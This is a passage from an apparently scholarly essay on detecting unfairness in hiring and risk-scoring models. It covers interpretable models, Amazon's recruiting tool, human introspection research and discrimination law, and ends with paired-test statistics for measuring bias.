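A biased model can also be evidence about the people it learned from. Mullainathan infers from news reports that Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool had learned to predict what the company's own staff would do with a résumé. If so, it was built to repeat their preferences. Many people welcomed Amazon's decision to scrap it, but he points out that the company still had the hiring process that produced the tool. The magazine *Pacific Standard* reports that the same four scholars similarly suggested in an earlier working paper that a model's bias can expose its creators' unconscious bias in a form that is measurable, and so usable in court.

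The two studies support some parts of this argument better than others. Changing a patient's race and re-running the health-care algorithm would not have exposed its bias, because the score would have stayed the same. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with later illness, and with enough data they could have made the same comparison for doctors' referrals. But they could not have looked up the quantity each doctor was trying to predict and replaced it with a better one.

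The contrast is also somewhat uneven, because Bertrand and Mullainathan worked from outside, without the employers' knowledge, while the health-care team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' medical records. Obermeyer and colleagues call this access unusual. Researchers generally have to study commercial algorithms from outside, using methods much like those of the résumé experiment. But the team did not have to work out how the algorithm combined its inputs, so of Burrell's sources of opacity, secrecy would have prevented the study but complexity would not.

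### The argument in court

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) applies the argument to discrimination law, where claimants have often struggled to trace an unequal outcome to one particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court did not let women who had worked for the retailer bring their claims together, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the Court saw no common method behind them. A model used for every applicant is much easier to treat as one practice. In 2025, a federal court let a group claim over the software company Workday's screening system go forward, calling the system a "unified policy".

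Kim and Eisler think models help claimants at the later stages too. An employer defending a model must justify its particular inputs and weights, and a claimant who proposes a fairer alternative can have someone build it and measure the difference. They add that a company whose own engineers can't explain its model will struggle to prove the model is related to the job. That last advantage depends on the standard of proof, which the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would lower for employers. Kim and Eisler reply that a later administration can reverse such an opinion.

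Proponents of this view concede that there has been no wave of successful discrimination cases, which they attribute to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that a model screened them. Those who do know see only their own result, but they need everyone's results to show a pattern.

### Records and access

None of these writers thinks that models, as companies now use them, are easy to examine. Sunstein and his co-authors say that algorithms, as applied today, can increase the risk of discrimination, and that discrimination will become easier to detect only with the right changes to law and regulation. Mullainathan wants firms to store everything that went into a model, including the data they used to build and test it, and he wants a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. He cites financial markets, where firms already keep and report detailed records without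 revealing their commercial secrets.

Models used in hiring are still hard for outsiders to examine. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a survey of public statements by 18 vendors of screening tools. The vendors rarely disclosed their methods or how they tried to avoid bias. Kim and Eisler propose that testers submit invented applicants, that employers report outcomes by protected group, and that regulators gain a right to see aggregate results without the source code.

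Outcome reports would not have revealed the bias in the health-care algorithm, though. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm put forward automatically, so a report of outcomes by race would have made it appear to favour them. The bias appeared only when the researchers added data on how ill the patients were.

Suppose the warehouse company rents its model from a vendor that retrains it every three months, overwrites the old weights and deletes the training files. If the rejected applicant complains after five months, nobody can rerun her file through the model that scored it, and the current model might give her a different score, such as 55. Nobody can check whether the training files included enough women with employment gaps either. The company has only a score and a date, which is less evidence than it would have from the recruiter, who could at least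 answer questions under oath.

Retraining a model does not necessarily prevent an investigation. When an audience member raised the problem, Mullainathan answered that the objective stays fixed and written down even as the model changes, and that storage is usually cheap except at the scale of something like Google Search. But the vendor must choose to store the files or be legally required to do so. Mullainathan also said that if he wanted to discriminate and had to store everything, the first thing he would do is avoid using an algorithm. A firm that wants to discriminate has no such reason to avoid algorithms if it has no duty to keep records.

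### A general-purpose language model

The argument is harder to apply when an employer asks a general-purpose language model to rate applicants out of 100. The developer trained the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and then to give answers that people or other programs rated highly. Nobody chose a label to define a good warehouse supervisor. The employer never sees the training data, so it can't say which past judgements of workers the model learned from. The employer's written instruction is on record, but "rate this applicant's suitability" is hardly more specific than "fit".

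The employer can still run altered files through the model. Language models usually include some randomness, so the same file can get different scores, but Kim and Eisler argue that the pattern over many runs is stable and can be tested. They cite an experiment in which several models scored about 361,000 résumés and the scores showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

Detecting a small gap takes many runs. Suppose a model passes a file 50% of the time with a man's name and 46% of the time with a woman's. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 7 points, enough to hide the gap. With 10,000 runs of each, chance would move it by only about 0.7 points, and the gap would be clear.

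An employer that rents a language model is at the greatest disadvantage when it tries to correct unfairness. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace the label and retrain the model, but the employer can only reword the instruction, hide applicants' names or switch to another model. It can test whether each change narrows the gap, but if the developer withdraws that version of the model, it has to test again on the new one.

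## The view that opaque models hide unfairness and should be replaced

An employer that scores applicants with a three-line checklist can look for unfair rules by reading it, while checking a language model may take thousands of test runs. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, lenders and hospitals should replace opaque models with interpretable ones for decisions that deeply affect people's lives.

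### The argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, mainly objects to keeping an opaque model and attaching a post-hoc explanation to it. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the opaque model in every case, the company could use the imitation instead. So as long as the opaque model does something the simpler one can't, the explanation must be wrong about some people.

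Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. If a hiring model screened 1,000 applicants, such an explanation would be wrong about 100 of the model's decisions. Those 100 could include most of the women with employment gaps, and an auditor who relied on the explanation would then be misled about the people who might have a complaint.

An explanation can also predict nearly every decision a model makes and still give the wrong reason. Suppose a model predicts rearrest using only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation could reproduce most of its predictions by using race, and would then wrongly attribute a Black defendant's high-risk rating to his race. Rudin thinks journalists made roughly this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Conversely, an imitation built on age and criminal history could hide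 a model's use of race.

None of this would justify giving up opaque models if they were much more accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

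Rudin also gives a general reason to expect simple models to do well. When data is limited, many different models are usually about equally accurate. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a larger set is more likely to include a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data and doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists in any particular case.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies would struggle to make money from a model anyone can copy.

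### Two rearrest models in full

One of Rudin's examples is a list of rules that a program called CORELS fitted to records from Broward County, Florida. The program looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. It produced this list:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
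2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, give a points score for the same county. It estimates the chance of a new charge within two years:

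chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 − points))

No points means a 12% chance, one point 27%, two points 50% and three points 73%. Suppose the 23-year-old charged with burglary has two prior offences, each a single misdemeanour charge, and the later one was 18 months ago:

| Question | Points if yes | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger at the current charge? | 1 | 1 |
| Four or more prior misdemeanour charges? | 1 | 0 |
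| Any charge in the last three years? | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 |

The score gives him a 50% chance of a new charge, and the second rule on the list predicts an arrest. His lawyer can check both results in a minute. If the court's file records one offence twice, correcting it leaves him with one prior offence, and the list predicts no arrest. If a clerk mistyped the date of the later charge, which was actually four years ago, his score drops by one point and his estimated risk falls to 27%.

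Errors of this kind are harder to catch in a long questionnaire. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if staff enter 1% of them wrongly, more than half of all files will contain a mistake. (The exact figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with 3% for a form with three inputs.)

The lawyer can also object to the rules themselves. The first rule on the list treats a man of 19 differently from a woman of 19 with the same record, which is explicit disparate treatment. The second will stop applying to the defendant on his 24th birthday, even if nothing else about him changes. The points score counts charges whether or not they led to a conviction. The judge can also see that neither model uses the burglary itself or the missed court date, and can weigh those separately without counting them twice.

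*No silver bullet* argues that even short rule lists can mislead, because people who use one to explain a prediction may cite conditions that made no difference. For example, a man of 22 with five prior offences reaches the third rule only because neither of the first two applies to him, so he might think his age counted against him. But anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction at any age. A computer can quickly remove such irrelevant conditions.

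Reading a score also doesn't show whether it will work somewhere else. Wang and colleagues' score for Kentucky ignores age and gives one point each for reaching two, three and five prior arrests. If each of the defendant's offences began with an arrest, the Kentucky score would give him one point and a risk of 27%. Part of the difference is that this score predicts only new charges that end in conviction. But Wang and colleagues also found that models trained in one place were generally less accurate in the other.

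### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known case of a trained model that discriminated against women. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters using accounts from five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a specific job type and location. The team trained them on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The models recognised about 50,000 terms, and the tool rated each candidate from one to five stars.

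Amazon's résumé-rating tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral, though Dastin does not report what test revealed this. Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

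Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* treats the case as an example of AI's transparency problems, but it is a mixed example. Amazon noticed the bias within about a year and could name some of the words responsible, so the tool wasn't too opaque for its builders to find unfairness in it. Outsiders learned of the bias only in 2018, because Amazon had kept the project secret.

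Complexity mattered more when the company tried to fix the tool, because any of 50,000 terms might be a proxy for sex. A formula with one weight per term would have had the same problem, since a person could read any single weight but not all of them together. A short model, which Rudin prefers, would have helped, but one using only five words might have chosen even worse candidates.

Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the case. Like Mullainathan, Logg treats the tool as evidence of bias in Amazon's own hiring, and suggests that the company could have removed words such as "executed" from résumés before anyone read them. That reading assumes the models learned to predict whom Amazon had hired, which Dastin doesn't report. If they learned only to recognise résumés like those the company usually received, the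 bias is better evidence about who applied than about the managers.

### The accuracy gap

Wang and colleagues, including Rudin, used rearrest data to test Rudin's claim about accuracy. They compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who didn't. For two-year predictions, the AUCs of the best interpretable and best opaque models differed by at most 1.7 percentage points in Broward County and 0.9 in Kentucky.

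The best interpretable models, such as the explainable boosting machine (EBM), were more complex than three-line scores. An EBM adds up the contributions of individual inputs and a few pairs of inputs. A curve for each input shows how much each value adds to the score, and charts do the same for the pairs. In Kentucky, the EBM's AUC was 75.1% for white defendants and 74.2% for Black defendants, compared with 70.8% and 70.5% for the three-line score. So most of the loss in accuracy came from making an interpretable model short enough to calculate in one's head.

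Researchers disagree about how readable additive models are when they also consider pairs of inputs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the charts for these pairs are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative forces each chart into a simple hill shape. On six benchmark datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models that consider inputs one at a time, and nearly as accurate as those that also consider pairs.

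In broader comparisons, opaque models have an edge on average. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in *TabArena*, including an explainable boosting machine, on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. The four best individual models were all opaque, and a combination of all 16 did better still. But the ranking counts how often one model beats another, so it doesn't show whether the wins were large enough to matter to a court or an employer.

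Other results are more favorable to interpretable models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM ranked above XGBoost, a popular opaque model, on a collection of problems that involved predicting a quantity. But hiring and bail decisions usually call for a yes-or-no prediction. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found no stable ranking among interpretable methods on 79 datasets for yes-or-no prediction. A court would therefore have to try several methods on its own records, and those that search for the shortest models take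 much longer to train.

In lending, *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) attributes the popularity of opaque models to their better predictions, even though regulators require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Rudin's counterexample is a 2018 contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. An interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize.

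On tabular data, then, Rudin is right that the accuracy gap is often small, but it isn't always zero. The proposed ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so a vendor whose opaque model was half a point more accurate could argue that it was exempt. The weaker proposal avoids this problem because it makes the size of the gap known and lets the court decide whether half a point justifies using a model it can't read.

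### Free text

The argument for replacing opaque models is weakest for the language models that now read CVs. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to tables with meaningful columns, not to raw data such as pixels or sound, where the choice of algorithm makes a real difference. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly finds that large neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful, while simpler models compete well on tables.

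A word's meaning depends on its context. "Managed" is a good sign in "managed a team of 12" and a bad one in "managed to finish one project". A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts them, layer by layer, according to the surrounding words. This lets it distinguish the two uses, but the calculation involves so many weights that no short list of rules can reproduce it. A points score for individual words would be easier to follow, but it would treat both uses of "managed" alike.

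An employer could instead turn each CV into a table and score the entries, giving, for example, two points for experience of supervising people and one for a forklift licence. Someone still has to decide whether "ran the night shift" counts as supervising. If a language model decides, that step is opaque, although the warehouse applicant could see the entry and dispute it. To work out how many points each entry should get, the employer also needs outcomes for many past recruits, which a small firm won't have. A language model can rate applicants without those records.

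Rudin's group has tried to make neural networks for images partly readable. One of its networks identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head, with typical parts from its training pictures and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was derived from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not necessarily why they were scored as similar.

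### A readable rule can still be unfair

Like Duke Power's diploma requirement, the points score for Broward County could be unfair even though anyone can read it. Suppose two 25-year-old men have committed the same misdemeanours, but police bring charges twice as often in the first man's neighbourhood. The first man has four prior charges and the second has two, and both were charged with something last year. The first scores three points, for an estimated risk of 73%, and the second scores two, for a risk of 50%. Anyone can see which line of the score separates them, but they would need data on policing to see that this line exaggerates the difference.

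An interpretable model can also be trained on a bad label. If the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had been a three-line score for predicting medical spending, it could still have underestimated Black patients' needs, and each line might have looked reasonable.

Rudin claims that bias can be much easier to detect and debate in interpretable models, not that these models are automatically fair. A lawyer who objects to the line about prior charges can propose counting convictions instead and ask for a new score to compare with the old one. Wang and colleagues add that judges who decide without a model also rely on arrest records. In Kentucky, the researchers predicted only charges that led to convictions, partly to make the model depend less on whom the police arrest.

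But they assessed the fairness of their models by checking whether people with the same score reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race or sex, rather than by reading the models. In Kentucky, they found that the rates were roughly similar for Black and white defendants and for men and women. In Broward County, they had only 1,956 records, too few for a reliable answer, even though the score was just as easy to read. They also warn that existing techniques for making a model fairer generally transform it in ways people can't follow. A court that wanted a fairer three-line score might therefore have to change the score's inputs or label by hand.

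## The view that people are as opaque as models, and the replies

A lawyer can check a three-line risk score in a minute but cannot check a judge's hunch. Courts accept hunches as long as the judge gives reasons. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that the reasons people give may not be the ones that led to their decisions, and that demanding much more of a model is a double standard.

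### The double-standard argument

The argument borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain a system's behaviour in terms of its physics, its design, or the beliefs and aims of a rational agent. A recruiter uses the last approach, which Dennett called the intentional stance, when she explains that she rejected an applicant with a two-year gap because she wanted someone with recent experience. We don't expect her to describe what happened in her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of models should take the same form, giving the facts that counted for and against the applicant and leaving out the "architectural innards".

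They accept that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost, but they worry that some proposed regulations set a higher standard for models than is necessary or helpful. They respond similarly to concerns about bias, arguing that people are biased too, so the existence of biased models can't by itself justify a stricter standard for models.

In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough if it tracks the system's behaviour, though some cases need a deeper one. Zerilli's test is whether the explanation lets people predict the system's decisions much better than chance, and at least as well as people's explanations of their own decisions predict what they decide. If the explanation given for the warehouse applicant's low score is her employment gap, a similar file without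 the gap should usually score higher.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the 2019 argument to two premises: that opaque models are at least as transparent as people, and that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from the models. The case that people are opaque comes largely from psychology.

### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers also found a preference for items on the right when 378 people judged four different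 nightgowns.

In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. That pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. In explaining their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs, and said instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably influenced them, but these reports were unreliable. For some answers nobody reported an influence, while for one answer 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as the cue was estimated to have affected.

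A third experiment is closer to a job interview. Students watched one of two recordings of a teacher with a European accent, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in the cold group insisted that disliking these features had made them dislike him, but the experiment showed the reverse. A recruiter who dislikes an applicant for some other reason could just as sincerely blame the applicant's accent.

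People also report being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the episode, but 86% of those who read the description said it added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have much the same effect.

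Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they work out what would plausibly have caused their reaction, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing their own thinking. People's answers are therefore right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't.

The researchers admitted to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. Even if that is right, it does little to help the warehouse applicant, who wants to know what caused her rejection.

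The stocking experiment also couldn't show which shoppers had been swayed by position. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

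Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted those mentioned afterwards. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. People who could take as long as they wanted did somewhat better, but still noticed no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces at the time. Some participants praised features that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

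The researchers called this choice blindness, and it also occurs with food and drink. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched samples of jam and tea after people had picked a favourite, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

These experiments show that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not that they usually do. Someone who invents a reason after a card trick may still give a true one when nobody has switched the cards. The choices in the experiments also had no consequences. A recruiter's one-minute rejection may resemble those choices, but a judge who writes out the grounds for detention has more time and more reason to check that they are accurate.

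Newer evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier work implied. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people know how they choose between homes or films, in five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between two options with nine listed features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. They then reported how much each feature had counted. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices and compared them with the reported ones.

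The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match. Many people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding those people the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other participants saw all of a person's choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly. They were less accurate than the person who had made the choices, which suggests that people have some inside knowledge of how they decide. Morris and colleagues found more accuracy than decision scientists had predicted.

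The old and new results conflict less than they seem to. A listed feature such as kitchen quality is a noticeable and plausible reason for choosing a home, so Nisbett and Wilson's theory also predicts that people will report its influence accurately. A recruiter may likewise know how much she values experience without knowing that a name or the order of the files affected her judgment. She may also have a reason to hide the effect of a name, while people choosing a home have little reason to hide that they want a good kitchen. So people's accounts are probably least reliable about the influences that matter most in an investigation of discrimination.

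### Why people seem easier to understand

The public may worry more about opaque models than about opaque people because people think they understand human decisions better. Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner tested this explanation in experiments that Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, written for the British Psychological Society. Participants read about an expert or an algorithm predicting reoffending, looking for disease in a scan or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. In all three cases, participants who read about the expert thought they understood the decision process better than those who read about the algorithm did.

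Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide. Trying to explain something usually makes people more realistic about how well they understand it. Ratings fell for both, but further for the human expert, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume that an expert's mind works like their own. Telling participants that a layperson could easily judge the risk of reoffending increased their false sense of understanding the human expert, but not the algorithm. When participants listed ways they differed from a radiologist, they rated their understanding of the radiologist lower. Listing differences from an algorithm did not lower their rated understanding of the algorithm.

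The experiments measured how well people thought they understood, so they can't show that experts and algorithms are equally opaque. They do support Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion that people hold models to a higher standard partly because they overestimate how well they understand each other. Young offers another reason to trust experts, which is that judges have come through a long and competitive career. A strong record of good decisions might earn an algorithm similar trust.

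### The case for asking more of models

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh give two arguments for holding models to a higher standard than people. One begins with Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down.

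Described in terms of beliefs and aims, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That description is accurate but useless for preventing another crash, because it omits the reliance on a single sensor. Investigators had to examine the design to find that fault. The error in the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was also in its design, which used spending as the label. Saying that the algorithm gave a patient a low score because it "expected" the patient to need little care would not have revealed that error.

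We sometimes explain people this way too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder and don't look for an intention to insult. But nobody can yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of a brain, whereas engineers can often examine an algorithm's design and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that designers are more responsible for what their algorithms do than anyone is for another person's decisions. They treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, for example if it would block a powerful opaque model that could lead to a breakthrough.

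Zerilli and colleagues already agree that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible, so this argument depends mostly on how much effort transparency takes. A vendor can disclose its label and training records fairly easily, but it can't so easily explain what each of a billion weights contributes. The argument therefore supports the demand for records better than the demand for interpretable models.

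The other argument denies that every model has "reasons" to report. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine an image-recognition network with 1,200 inputs, each recording the colour of one pixel. The network may detect dogs accurately with the help of an internal quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. If a model predicts car accidents from a driver's age and number of night trips, people can understand those factors as its reasons. They have nothing comparable to cite for the pixel formula, so they can only explain the design.

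How often this happens with hiring models is uncertain. Under Dennett's test, we can attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps predict what the system will do, and an explanation can pass that test without describing every internal quantity. "It marks down employment gaps" might predict a model's scores well even if the calculation is as strange as the formula. But if no description in ordinary terms predicts the scores, the model fails the standard Zerilli proposed.

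In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that fair procedure, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend more on understanding why the decision is correct than on understanding how the algorithm reached it. For discrimination, though, the cause can matter even when the decision is defensible. A recruiter might reject a woman because of her sex and then truthfully say that another applicant had more experience. The difference in experience would justify the choice of applicant, but it wouldn't show that the recruiter had treated her fairly.

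### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

The philosopher Uwe Peters disputes the claim that people and models are equally opaque. Peters argues that when people give a reason, they also commit themselves to acting on it. If a recruiter says she turned someone down for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid that, she has to make experience count in later decisions, so her explanation becomes more accurate over time even if it was wrong at first.

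Choice-blindness research gives this some support. In follow-up experiments, people who had defended the wrong photograph later tended to choose that face over the one they had preferred. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled participants about which side of a policy question they had taken. Many failed to notice and adopted the opposite view. The change could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the new view.

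A post-hoc explanation has no such effect on the model it describes. If the explanation gives the wrong reason for a defendant's risk score, as Rudin warned it might, it will stay wrong until a programmer notices and corrects it. Letting the explanation control the model would defeat the purpose of using a more complex model. The contrast with people is less clear for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, although that reasoning can also omit the cause of the decision.

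Peters adds that an expert's hunches may have begun as deliberate reasoning. A doctor who once learned to weigh symptoms step by step may now do so automatically and be unable to list the steps. Peters admits that people can absorb stereotypes in the same way, and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's. Peters knew of no study that compared how well explanations of human and model decisions predict later decisions.

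The argument is weakest on enforcement. Peters notes that people rarely accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, and takes this as a sign that the reasons are mostly reliable. But accusations could be rare because nobody checks. The warehouse applicant can't see whom the recruiter hired next, and "not quite the right fit" commits the recruiter to almost nothing. The argument works better for a judge whose written reasons can be reviewed by lawyers and a higher court. Even so, the man in jail can't use the judge's commitment about future cases to learn why he was detained.

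### Good enough for people, good enough for models?

Hill is willing to grant that people are no more transparent than models, but argues that this doesn't justify holding both to the same standard. In Hill's view, we tolerate opacity in people because their hidden thought processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and familiar from long experience. Models change quickly, are trained on very different data, and have different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that follows its instructions in a strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do.

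The same reasoning applies to discrimination. If someone fears that models will repeat human racism, Zerilli and colleagues can reply that people are racist too. That reply doesn't help if models discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. A tester who sends out paired résumés knows from decades of research that a name can affect a recruiter, but may not know which detail to change when testing a language model.

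Hill gives no measurements of how new or well hidden models' biases are, and probably overstates how alike people are, because the experienced judges in Englich's account disagreed widely about identical cases. Hill also cites theorems showing that a predictive algorithm can't satisfy every standard of fairness at once, even with undistorted data. But the theorems also apply to people's predictions, so a judge who estimates risk faces the same conflict.

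### If people know themselves as poorly as the experiments suggest

Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument from the plane crash still holds, because it doesn't depend on people knowing themselves. A court that can't find out why a judge detained someone can still demand to know which label a vendor used. Their argument about models without recognisable reasons also holds wherever such models exist. Hill accepts the psychology from the start, so Hill's reply depends only on whether models' hidden biases are stranger or more dangerous than people's.

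Peters's reply is partly right. People can hold themselves to a reason they invented, but this doesn't let them deliberately correct an influence they don't know about. A shopper who says they chose stockings for the knit may look for a good knit next time and still favour whichever pair is on the right. Similarly, a recruiter who resolves to judge applicants on experience may keep marking down those who live across the city.

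People's poor self-knowledge also doesn't settle whether an employer should remove a double standard by asking less of its model or more of its recruiters. The employer could, for instance, make recruiters write down their criteria before they open the files and compare their decisions across groups afterwards.

Much of the disagreement between the three views is about facts. Mullainathan's optimism about models depends on investigators being able to detect unfairness by testing a model's decisions, without following how it reached them. The comparison with people also depends on whether they treat groups more or less unequally than models do on the same task. Rudin expects post-hoc explanations to mislead, while Zerilli expects reason-like explanations to be good enough, so it matters whether explanations reveal bias. Investigators need access to the relevant decisions, records or model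 to find a bias, and finding it helps applicants and defendants only if someone corrects it.

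## Can unfairness be detected from decisions alone?

The workers at Duke Power won their case with census figures and pass rates. Several statistical tests work similarly, using the input files, the decisions and sometimes what happened to people afterwards, so they apply equally to a recruiter, a checklist and a model with a billion weights.

### Paired tests

If a model has fixed weights and no random element, one pair of files can be enough to detect bias. When the warehouse applicant's score rises from 41 to 52 under a man's name, the name caused the increase. People and language models vary from one judgement to the next, so a tester needs many pairs and a way to tell bias from chance.

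Suppose testers send one matched pair of applications to each of 200 employers:

| | Woman called back | Woman not called back |
|---|---|---|
| Man called back | 20 | 21 |
| Man not called back | 9 | 150 |

In 170 pairs, the man and the woman got the same result, which reveals nothing about which sex employers prefer. Only the 30 split pairs carry that information. If sex made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and about 15 would go each way. A statistic that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 measures how far the split is from even:

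(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here *b* is the number of employers who called only the man and *c* the number who called only the woman. The result is 12² ÷ 30, or 4.8. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 4.8 or more about 3% of the time.

If instead 60 employers called only the man and 48 called only the woman, the men would still be 12 callbacks ahead, but the statistic would fall to 144 ÷ 108, or 1.3. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in four. The same bias is therefore harder to detect in erratic decision-makers than in consistent ones.

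Testing a single employer is harder still. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, each employer typically received only four applications. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) used results from the whole experiment to draw inferences about individual jobs. They compared how often each pattern of callbacks occurred with how often it would occur if nobody discriminated. They estimated that employers discriminated by race in at least 13% of all jobs, and in at least 72% of jobs where the employer called both white applicants and neither Black one. In a more recent experiment, the corresponding estimates were 17% and 85%. A few employers discriminated heavily, while most barely did.

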